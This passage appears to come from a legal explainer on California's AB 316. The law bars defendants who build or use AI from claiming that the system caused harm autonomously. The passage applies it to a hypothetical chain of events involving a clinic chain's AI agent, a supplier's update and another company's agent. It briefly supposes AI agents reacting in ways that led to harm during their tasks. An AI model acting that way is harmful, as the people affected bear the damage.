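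California's AB 316, which became law in October 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The clinic chain could therefore argue that nobody would have expected the supplier to change the unit or another company's agent to react as it did, but not that its own agent had acted autonomously. The statute has no effect on a supplier whose ordering tool contains no AI, even though its update started the sequence.
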